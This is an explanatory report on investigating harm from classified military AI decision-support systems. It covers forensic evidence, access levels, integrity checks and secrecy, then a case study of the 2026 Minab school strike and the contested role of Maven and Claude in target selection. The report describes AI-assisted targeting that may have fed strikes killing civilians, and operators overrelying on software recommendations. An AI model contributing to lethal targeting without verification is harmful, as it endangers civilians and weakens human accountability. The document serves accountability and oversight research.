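# Investigating Harm from AI Decisions When the Model and Data Are Classified

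## What an investigation needs from an AI system, and how secrecy limits it

A forensic investigation of an AI system tries to establish, after something has gone wrong, what the system did, why it did it and who or what was responsible. Most of the evidence is digital: the model, its training data and the records of its use. Military and intelligence agencies increasingly run AI models on classified networks, where the law bars most people from seeing that evidence. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May 2026 to put their models on such networks. If one of these models is involved in a death, the inquiry may have to reach findings about a system its members cannot examine, using records that belong to the body under investigation.

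In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry guards a supply road with a classified decision-support system. The software uses camera feeds and intelligence reports to rate approaching vehicles and recommend a response, but an officer makes the formal decision. One night it rates a van as a probable attack and recommends that the checkpoint open fire. The duty officer accepts eleven seconds later, and the driver, an electrician on his way home, dies. The company that developed the model investigates its own product, and the ministry reviews its own records. Parliament also sets up an outside inquiry. The ministry gives the inquiry the text of the recommendation, the time, and a letter stating that the system worked as designed.

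The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An expert who has them can rerun the model and examine its inner workings. The training data can show whether the fault was there from the start, for example because nearly every white van in the data belonged to an attacker. An investigation of a single night's decision, though, would naturally start with the model's input. This includes the prompt (the instructions and the request that the software passed to the model) and the retrieved documents, which are reports that the software pulled from a database and added to the prompt. One false intelligence report among them could account for the whole rating. Logs record when the system ran, which version was used and what it produced. The configuration includes settings such as the score above which the system recommends force,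 and a carelessly chosen threshold can lead to a death even if the model is sound.

The record of the operator's actions (what the officer saw, what he clicked, how long he took) matters because custodians often argue that the software decided nothing. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes an example, *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), in which Canada's immigration authorities presented their Chinook 3+ software as merely a user interface. But the software showed a risk score to the officers who decided visa applications, and let them pick from ready-made reasons for refusal.

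### Access, and the order in which evidence disappears

How much of this material an investigator can obtain limits what the investigation can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore classifies investigations by access. An investigator with white-box access can examine the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced them. Grey-box access covers deployment records such as logs, prompts, retrieved documents and configuration, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In the van case, the company has white-box access, the ministry has grey-box access and the inquiry has black-box access. The inquiry's access is limited even for black-box access, because it has one output and cannot run further inputs through the model.

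Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a fictional incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspect document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. These confidence grades come from an invented case, and nobody has yet tried the scheme across a body of real investigations. The ordering still seems right, but real access tends to be patchier than three levels suggest. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without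 the instructions in force at the time.

Some evidence is also lost much sooner than other evidence. In ordinary computer forensics, the rule is to collect the most perishable evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule for AI systems, using nine layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the van.

| Order of loss | Evidence | What happens to it | Who could reach it in the van case |
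|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Processor memory holding the model's intermediate calculations | The next request may overwrite it | Nobody, unless the ministry had fitted capture tools |
| 2 | The full prompt with retrieved documents | Usually vanishes with the request unless software saves it | The ministry |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | Survives only if capture is already running | The ministry |
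| 4 | Memory of the host computer | Recoverable in principle, with immature tools | The ministry |
| 5 | Logs of requests, outputs and routing | Persist if someone switched logging on | The ministry |
| 6 | The database of retrievable documents | Changes as staff add and remove files | The ministry, as a snapshot |
| 7 | Records of the system's actions and its stored memory | Persist where the software keeps them | The ministry |
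| 8 | Weights | Stable | The company |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Most stable | The company |

The evidence in the upper rows survives only if someone arranged to save it before the incident. If nobody saved the full prompt, no court order can recover it, which is why laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. The weights and training data in the bottom rows may still exist years later, and they are often the best evidence of why a model went wrong, but they stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". In a classified programme the state also decides who may look, so an outside inquiry depends on both the developer and the state for access to the evidence that lasts longest.

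### Five guarantees

An investigation can try to give five assurances, here called forensic guarantees, about a past decision: identity, integrity, completeness, reproduction and explanation. One can fail without the others failing.

Identity is the assurance that the model under examination is the one that ran at the time. Suppose the ministry installed a new version nine days after the shooting. The company can supply a file labelled with the old version number, but the label is weak evidence that the model is the same. Such changes are ordinary in real deployments. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors'. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that work on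 Maven, a military platform supplied by Palantir, had moved months earlier. Anyone who tested Maven in September to explain a recommendation from the start of the year would have tested a different model.

Integrity is the assurance that nobody has altered a record since its creation. The standard tool for checking it is a hash, a short fingerprint that an algorithm computes from a file. Changing one digit among a model's billions of weights changes the hash, and with a sound algorithm nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If the ministry's computers had hashed each log entry on writing it and sent the hash to a court registry, an inspector could later recompute the hash and detect any edit. The registry would not need to see the entry. But a hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so a log entry that was false when written would still match.

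A commitment uses the same idea in advance. The custodian publishes a value that fixes a secret file without revealing it, typically a hash of the file combined with a random number. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses against the hash. Hash trees and zero-knowledge proofs extend the technique. If the ministry had published a commitment to the weights on the day of installation, it could not later have given an inspector a different file without detection. Even then, the commitment would show only that the ministry had that file, not whether the file produced the recommendation about the van. Establishing that requires what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable and time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration and stored documents behind it. They list it among the capabilities the field still lacks.

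It is harder to show that the record is complete, with nothing relevant missing. If the system had rated the same van harmless at an earlier checkpoint and the ministry's export left that entry out, every entry the inquiry received would still match its hash. Numbering the entries, or computing each entry's hash partly from the previous entry's hash, exposes a deletion in the middle of the sequence, but neither method can reveal an event that the system never logged.

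Reproduction, or replay, means running the same model on the same inputs and settings to see whether the same output results. Many generative models choose among likely outputs partly by chance, so a faithful replay needs the random seed and sampling settings as well as the prompt and the state of the document database. Fixed weights alone do not guarantee the same output, although ISOO (2026), a notice from the US Information Security Oversight Office, describes "closed" AI systems as giving consistent output for identical inputs and offers pre-trained models without updates as an example. If the ministry lacks the seed, it can still replay the van's data a hundred times to estimate how often the system recommends firing, which a single replay cannot show. Ninety-seven recommendations to fire would point to a settled tendency in the system, whereas three would mean that the night's output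 was rare.

The last guarantee, explanation, is a supported account of why the system produced its output and whether that output caused the harm. White-box methods can trace an output back towards particular training examples or inspect the model's internal activity, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators and warn that in large models they are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently. Showing that the output caused the harm requires different evidence. An inquiry that found a defect in the model would still have to show that the defect changed what happened at the checkpoint, because the officer might have expected an attack and fired anyway. Such human error long predates current models. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, cites military researchers who attributed about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012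 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring cause.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Unlike hashes and commitments, which let a custodian bind itself while keeping the material secret, a security clearance lets a chosen person see it. The US system is still based on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and ISOO confirmed in March 2026 that the order's rules apply to classified information in AI systems. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the rules, a reader must generally show the agency head that they are eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the particular information. The material may not leave the agency's premises without permission. If the van inquiry worked under similar rules, its members would read the logs in the ministry's building, after the ministry had agreed that they needed to.

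Classification also extends to what the investigators write. Training material from the National Academies instructs staff to mark any new document at the highest classification level of the information it contains. An inquiry report that quotes one secret log line therefore takes on that line's classification until someone removes or declassifies the line.

Private companies also withhold evidence, but on different legal grounds. Cen and colleagues find a recurring problem in litigation over AI and other automated systems. The party seeking access must first show why it needs the model or the data, and it cannot show this without information that only the other side has. They call the result the "privatization of proof". They surveyed 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, and found that courts refused to order disclosure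 in 21.

Those figures are discouraging, but they also mean that judges can order disclosure and sometimes do. A trade secret protects its owner's competitive interest, and a court outside the company weighs that interest against the other side's need for the information. With classification, the executive branch decides what is secret, and in cases like the van's it also operated the system. Sullivan adds that courts tend to defer heavily to the executive's assessments in national security matters, and that the state secrets privilege, the US government's right to withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, can keep even an evident failure from outside scrutiny. In civilian life, by contrast, judges notice legal citations invented by chatbots, and job applicants sue over discriminatory hiring tools.

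A second difference affects remedies. Cen and colleagues argue that forms of access are partly interchangeable, so a claimant without access to the model's internals may learn much the same from user logs, permission to query the model and enough computing power. A court may therefore be able to protect the company's most sensitive files and still let the case go forward. Classification makes this harder because it applies to information in whatever form it appears. If it is secret that a certain sensor covers the supply road, the logs, the prompts and the answers to test queries may all disclose that fact.

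### When the weights themselves become secret

A model can answer questions about a classified report without any change to its weights. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing going further and setting up secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the article's opening, which warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the training would take place in accredited data centres and that the Pentagon would first try unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

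The worry that models embed their training data has a technical basis. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for trained models, describes attacks that estimate whether a given record was in the training data and others that recover the data itself. In some cases researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a classifier's weights. Legal scholars have argued on such grounds that a model vulnerable to these attacks could count as personal data. By the same reasoning, if classified information can be recovered from a model's weights, the marking rule for new documents suggests that the weights should carry the same classification. ISOO's notice forbids staff to put classified information into unaccredited systems but has no rule on the status of weights trained on such information. Agencies will probably err on the side of secrecy,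 since future attacks may extract information that current ones cannot.

Withholding the weights does not remove the risk either. The same paper notes that, under an idealised model of training, the best test for whether a record was in the training data needs only a measure of how well the model fits that record. A query service that returns detailed scores could provide that measure. A custodian can therefore reasonably object to letting outsiders run test queries on such a model, but a black-box investigator depends on those queries. Secrets could also leak within the government. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the department could reveal secrets to personnel without the right clearance.

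The plan would also split full white-box access, which the access scheme treats as a single position, between the company and the government. The Pentagon would own the training data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. In the van case, the company would know how it built the model but not what data the model learned from, while the ministry would have the data but might lack the skill to trace its effects.

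### The loss of public test results

Investigators who cannot examine a model can still ask what the military knew about a system's faults before fielding it. In the United States, a main public source of such information for weapons in general has been the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, an office that Congress created in 1983 to assess whether weapons are ready for combat. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, as the watchdog group POGO documented in August. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) includes a more specific reason from an official, who said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of US vulnerabilities.

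The reason deserves some weight because software can collate scattered facts quickly, but it would also justify withdrawing almost any public record about the armed forces. It fits poorly with how the office carried out the removal, too. POGO found on 17 August that the reports were still on the department's website for anyone who knew their addresses, and it has since archived copies. Federal law also requires the office to produce an unclassified annual report and the department to post such reports publicly. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August.

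Whether the office keeps producing new reports may matter more than access to the old ones. After a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Defense News. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 251 to 152, according to POGO. A future inquiry may find that nobody independent ever tested the system it is investigating.

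### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of secret agencies and opaque models a "double black box." *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses her 2025 book on the idea. The outer box is the traditional secrecy of national security work, and the inner one is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow. Deeks argues that each box hinders the people who might have opened the other. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool or why an autonomous weapon failed, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks added that officials may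 avoid having to justify a decision at all, because the file is classified and the model cannot be explained.

Of the two boxes, secrecy obstructs more of an investigation than opacity, which mainly limits explanation. A technician can hash a set of weights, look for gaps in a log or replay an input without understanding how the model reasons, but secrecy prevents an outsider from doing so. Progress on four of the five guarantees therefore does not depend on first learning how to interpret models.

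Deeks would rely mostly on procedures that already exist for other secret activities. She proposes a statute, modelled on the rules for covert action, requiring the president to sign off on high-risk uses of AI and agencies to report them to Congress. She also favours an expert oversight board with access to classified information. A later inquiry could learn from the president's signature who approved the system at the checkpoint, but the statute would also have to require record-keeping to preserve the prompt from the night of the shooting.

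In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, agrees about the problem but doubts parts of the proposed solution. She points out that notification rules are designed for discrete, identifiable actions, whereas a system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock, so Congress would first have to define which AI-assisted decisions or incidents require notification. She also questions whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to use what they receive, and thinks AI companies are unlikely to restrain agencies they are eager to supply. She is more hopeful about secrecy itself than the "double black box" metaphor suggests. Congress has required declassification review of significant opinions from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications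 in secret, and the redacted texts have let the public see how certain programmes worked and whether the agencies obeyed the court's orders.

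## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The case has much in common with the invented checkpoint shooting. US forces were using a classified decision-support system, the Maven Smart System, to help choose targets in Iran, and the Pentagon has investigated the strike but kept its report secret. A UN mission, several news organisations and a group of conflict researchers have also investigated the strike, without the military's records. They have learned a lot about the missiles and the building but very little about the software.

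### From the strike to the withheld report

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the staff in Minab called parents to pick up their children early. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran places the strike between 10:30 and 11:30, according to a summary of its report by the activist site YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

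The US military had early signs that it was responsible. An anonymous official told AP that the military almost immediately had evidence of a strike on the school site. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July CNN report by Cohen, cites three anonymous sources who said that within a week the military had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, its standard check on what a strike hit. They said the results pointed to the United States. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it.

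On 11 March, The New York Times (2026), also citing unnamed officials, reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. A formal investigation followed. An official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the attack (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2026).

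On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. A few days earlier, 46 Senate Democrats had demanded an explanation of the strike, Air Force Times reported. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the government to publish its findings and Congress to hold a hearing on the role of automated systems in choosing targets.

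Pentagon officials have said that they gave the investigation to a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, but they have not named the officer. According to Cohen, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that CENTCOM has held it ever since. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, came closest to an official admission when he told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the word, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) dates the testimony to 19 May. In June, Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose", but he also said, "I don't think it was us."

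Pressure for the report grew over the summer. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a new demand on 13 July. In a letter that Cohen quotes, about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the department was doing to prevent a repeat. Some Republicans also wanted more. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". AP notes, by comparison, that the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

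On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) carried the same news, as did Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which added that the report had been nearly finished for months. No release was apparent by early December.

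### How many people died

The highest death tolls came early and from Iran. State media reported about 150 dead the day after the strike and soon raised the number to 168. The New York Times cited Iranian officials as saying at least 175 had died, and NPR reported at least 165. In late March, UN human rights chief Volker Türk referred to "a reported 168" (OHCHR, *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, 2026).

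In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The best check on his figure comes from Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war. Its researchers looked for a source separate from the government's list for each name, found one for 152 of the 156, and left the other four out of their minimum count. That minimum has since risen to 157 people identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. AP reports the group's full range as 157 to 168 dead.

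The UN mission's count of at least 156 is close to this. The UN's own summary, in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), gives more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children. The agreement is reassuring, but the counts are not fully independent. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so many of Airwars' sources are Iranian outlets that interviewed the families. Relatives told AP's contacts that they feared retribution for speaking out.

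### How a school stayed on a target list

The building's conversion was visible in satellite images. The New York Times found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished, found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters found that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

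The official target data did not reflect any of this. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintain the central database of potential targets, known as MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, the only correction came in 2019, when an analyst noticed the changes at the Minab site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. An anonymous official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets did not know.

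The DIA then passed CENTCOM a "target coding" that labelled the building as a military target, and CENTCOM officers used it to create the coordinates, according to people who briefed The New York Times on the preliminary findings. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against fresh images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, the investigators had not established why nobody did so, or whether the DIA had newer information it failed to send.

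Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the later checks, relying mostly on unnamed former officers. The base was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from a list that CENTCOM keeps and military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers look over each target again. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. An optional step called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is not known whether CENTCOM ordered the image comparison or target vetting for Minab.

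Officers plan strikes in Maven, a program that Palantir, a data analytics company, builds on its Gotham platform. Maven merges intelligence feeds and lets personnel assemble a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets, help rank them, and help work out details such as fuel and munitions. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

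Accounts of the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, are harder to reconcile. Albergotti reports that Claude scans and summarises documents inside Maven. Officials told The New York Times that it does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ only in wording, since one person's "point of interest" may be another's "suggested target". Whether Claude summarised documents or proposed targets matters to an investigator, because a model that summarised a file on the Minab base could have left out a detail about the school, whereas a model that proposed the base as a target could have put it on the first-day list.

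### What the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found

The military investigation had access that no outsider can match. Its investigators could question the people who planned and launched the strike, and could presumably inspect the databases and Maven itself. Everything public about its findings comes from anonymous officials, except for one word from Cooper.

Those officials do not all describe the same failure. AP's source described a breakdown in communication in which an analyst knew about the school but the target developers did not. CNN's sources said senior commanders decided to bypass warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of those sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Both accounts could be true, because a warning about the age of the data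 need not have mentioned a school. But if CNN's sources are right, the commanders had a reason to check and chose not to, so the fault does not lie only with an old database.

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises that account and lists four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. The headline presents AI as the only cause, which the newsletter's own text does not support. Another retelling, in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), attributes the error to Maven itself. Relying too much on a system differs from a fault in the system, and readers cannot check which one the investigators meant while the review remains secret.

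A named source has described one of the four causes. Wes Bryant joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 to lead its assessments of civilian harm. He told AP that Hegseth's cuts to the office stopped its work on the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and that people in the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date.

The investigation may also lack evidence that the military would normally have gathered. In the third stage of a battle damage assessment, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers read the interviews. A US official countered that the independent investigation was meant to replace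 the third stage, and that a body with no part in the strike had to do the work. That is a fair point, because the DIA supplied the faulty data and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But CENTCOM also has a conflict of interest, since it planned the strike, commissioned the investigation and has held the resulting report since April.

CNN's sources offered a motive for the missing stage. About a year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. That history makes their explanation plausible but does not show why CENTCOM acted as it did over Minab. The sources' positions are unknown, so readers cannot tell whether any work for an agency the report might blame.

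### What outsiders could establish

The UN mission had no access to US records. Its three members, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, lead a team that interviewed 73 people for a report on both the war and Iran's repression of protesters. The team also used satellite images, video, photographs, official Iranian statements and munitions analysis. It asked the United States for information and a meeting. According to Shalev, three letters were sent to Washington and none received a reply.

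The resulting report, A/HRC/63/61, is dated 14 September. The mission found seven detonation points across the school and the base, and concluded that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. Children had gone upstairs by the time the second arrived, and it hit the upper floor. Specialists identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. From the pattern of damage, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that missed the base and hit the school by accident.

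*UN Report*, Anzalone's (2026) article for Antiwar.com, opens by stating that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, but the passages it quotes are more qualified. The mission found that US forces acted recklessly and had not done enough to verify what the building was, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". That finding is consistent with officers aiming at what they took to be a naval building, so "intended" need not mean they knew it was a school. The mission concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the attack was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

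According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the White House and the State Department rejected the report. They attacked the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither offered a different account of the missile's path or the target data.

Journalists and researchers reached similar conclusions about the weapon using other methods. The New York Times verified a video from Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, that shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, worked out where the camera stood. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* (2026) reports that a March investigation by Amnesty International also held the United States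 responsible. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school, although its analysts found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

Trump has suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". Forged photographs are a reasonable concern in general, but here a forger would have had to fool several organisations working from different material, including years of satellite images that put the new wall at roughly the same date. Because many people hold copies of this evidence, no single custodian can quietly change it, a protection that the military's software records lack.

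Outsiders were much less able to explain the mistake. The UN report attributes the most likely explanation, a failure of verification that included reliance on outdated intelligence, to "credible civil society organizations". Those organisations could see from public images that the building had changed, but they could learn what the DIA's entry looked like on 28 February, and who opened it, only from officials willing to talk to the press. Several reports that appear to confirm one another on this point may therefore rely on the same few sources.

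### Human error, or a part for AI

The case for human error alone rests mainly on reporting from March. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would probably have done better, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. A similar error occurred in 1999, when the CIA gave the military faulty data from old maps and a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people.

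AI might have caught the mistake, but it could still have played a part in the strike. Albergotti's account of how the base became a target is largely an inference from normal practice. He writes that the base was "likely" on the old list and that reviewers "would have" checked it. He also writes that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, but the officials Klare cited said that Maven was identifying top-priority targets in this campaign.

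*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, takes the opposing view. It accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but objects that systems such as Maven carried it into decisions faster and on a larger scale than before, leaving fewer chances to verify it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, more than 3,000 targets were hit in the first days. No staff could have given each one the attention that a target received when planning took days.

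This argument is persuasive about the campaign as a whole but weaker about one building. Fixed targets like the Minab base can stay on a list for years, and planners without Maven might well have struck it on the first day too. The authors also had no access to Maven's records. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, another international law blog, still qualifies Maven's use in the Minab strike with an "if", and Just Security, a US law and policy site, lists human failure, an AI-assisted system, or both as possibilities under investigation.

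The March and September reports may conflict less than they seem to. In March, officials were mostly explaining where the wrong label came from. Their answer, that people failed to update an old entry, is well supported by several separate accounts and public images. "Overreliance on AI" would explain why nobody caught the wrong label before the launch. On present evidence, the most likely account is that people made the original error and that the speed of AI-assisted planning may have reduced the chance of correcting it. The evidence for AI's role is a single news report about a secret document.

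### The records that would decide it

Four kinds of records could settle how much the software contributed. The Pentagon and its agencies presumably hold them, and Palantir may hold some. In a lawsuit, the government could try to withhold them under the state secrets privilege.

| Record | What would point to human error alone | What would give the software a causal part |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history of the target's entry | Analysts labelled the building as military, and later reviewers left the label in place | An automated process created the label or renewed it without a person checking |
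| Maven's recommendation log | Planners picked the site from the old list, and Maven only displayed it | Maven proposed the site or moved it up the list for the first day |
| Model version and prompts | Claude processed nothing about the site | Claude summarised files on the site and left out a sign of the school or the age of the data |
| Reviewers' actions | A reviewer read the warning about old data and overrode it | Reviewers accepted Maven's ranking without opening the images or the warning |

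The entry history is probably the easiest to recover, because databases often keep a record of changes. It would show when the label was added and who last confirmed it. Explaining why the site was put forward for attack on 28 February would also require Maven's log. The prompts may already be gone, in which case nobody can reconstruct what information about Minab Claude was given, if any.

People might still disagree about what the reviewers' actions show. If the log recorded an officer approving forty targets in ten minutes, critics of Maven would call that overreliance on AI, while defenders would say the officer failed to do the job. An investigator could compare those ten minutes with the time officers spent on similar targets before Maven, and check whether the screen displayed the age of the data. If the database contained a warning that the program didn't display, the program's design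 contributed to the strike. If the warning was on the screen and the officer dismissed it, the case for human error is much stronger.

Anthropic is another possible source of evidence, depending on what access a developer has once its model runs on a classified network. Neither The New York Times nor Albergotti describes what access, if any, the company had to the military's copy of Claude. If Anthropic could see the prompts, investigators could compare its records with the Pentagon's. If it could not, the military and its contractors hold the only records. Whether the developer can change the model matters just as much. A developer that can update a model remotely could alter it between an incident and the inquiry, even without meaning to. If a government technician has to install each update, the installation records should show which version was running on the day of the incident.

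### The five guarantees at Minab

Outsiders know the names Maven and Claude, but no public account gives the version of either running on 28 February or confirms that officers used them for this target. Because the military has moved Maven off Anthropic's models, an investigator would need the February version, and it is unknown whether anyone preserved it.

It is also unknown whether the evidence has been altered. Press accounts of the review mention no hash or other seal on the target's entry, Maven's logs or the interviews. The Pentagon may have made sealed copies in the first week, but it has not said so publicly.

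The completeness requirement is not met. Outsiders have none of the internal records, and according to CNN's anonymous sources, nobody had ordered a standard intelligence review by early July. Better record-keeping in Maven would not have solved the problem of the 2019 note, which the analyst wrote in a different tool from the DIA's target database. If the DIA had hashed every entry in that database from the start, an inspector could have confirmed that the Minab entry was unaltered and that no entry was missing from the sequence, but would still have learned nothing about the school. A complete record of this strike has to cover the systems that should have supplied information to the database but did not.

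People outside the government cannot reproduce the system's output because they don't have the model, the prompts or the data. No account of the Pentagon's review mentions a replay, so it is unknown whether the investigators tried one. A replay could be informative even if Claude had no part in the strike. The investigators could give Maven the February data again and see whether it ranks the school among the first day's targets, then add the analyst's note and see whether the ranking changes.

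The requirement for an explanation is unmet for the software, Maven. There is a supported public account of the strike itself, in which US forces fired Tomahawks at a building that their data wrongly labelled as military. But no inquiry has published evidence of what Maven recommended about that building, or of whether a recommendation changed what the officers did. The House Democrats asked the Pentagon about Maven's role twelve days after the strike, and the public record still contains no answer.

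## Two aircraft shot down with automated air defence systems

The public record of the Minab strike includes none of the targeting software's logs. Investigators of two earlier incidents had more evidence. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and the Pentagon published much of what the ship's computers had recorded. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and British officers investigated alongside American ones. Both crews used secret, partly automated systems. The Vincennes' computers tracked the airliner correctly and the crew made the mistake, whereas the Patriot crew believed software that had mislabelled the Tornado.

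### Flight 655 and the Aegis tapes

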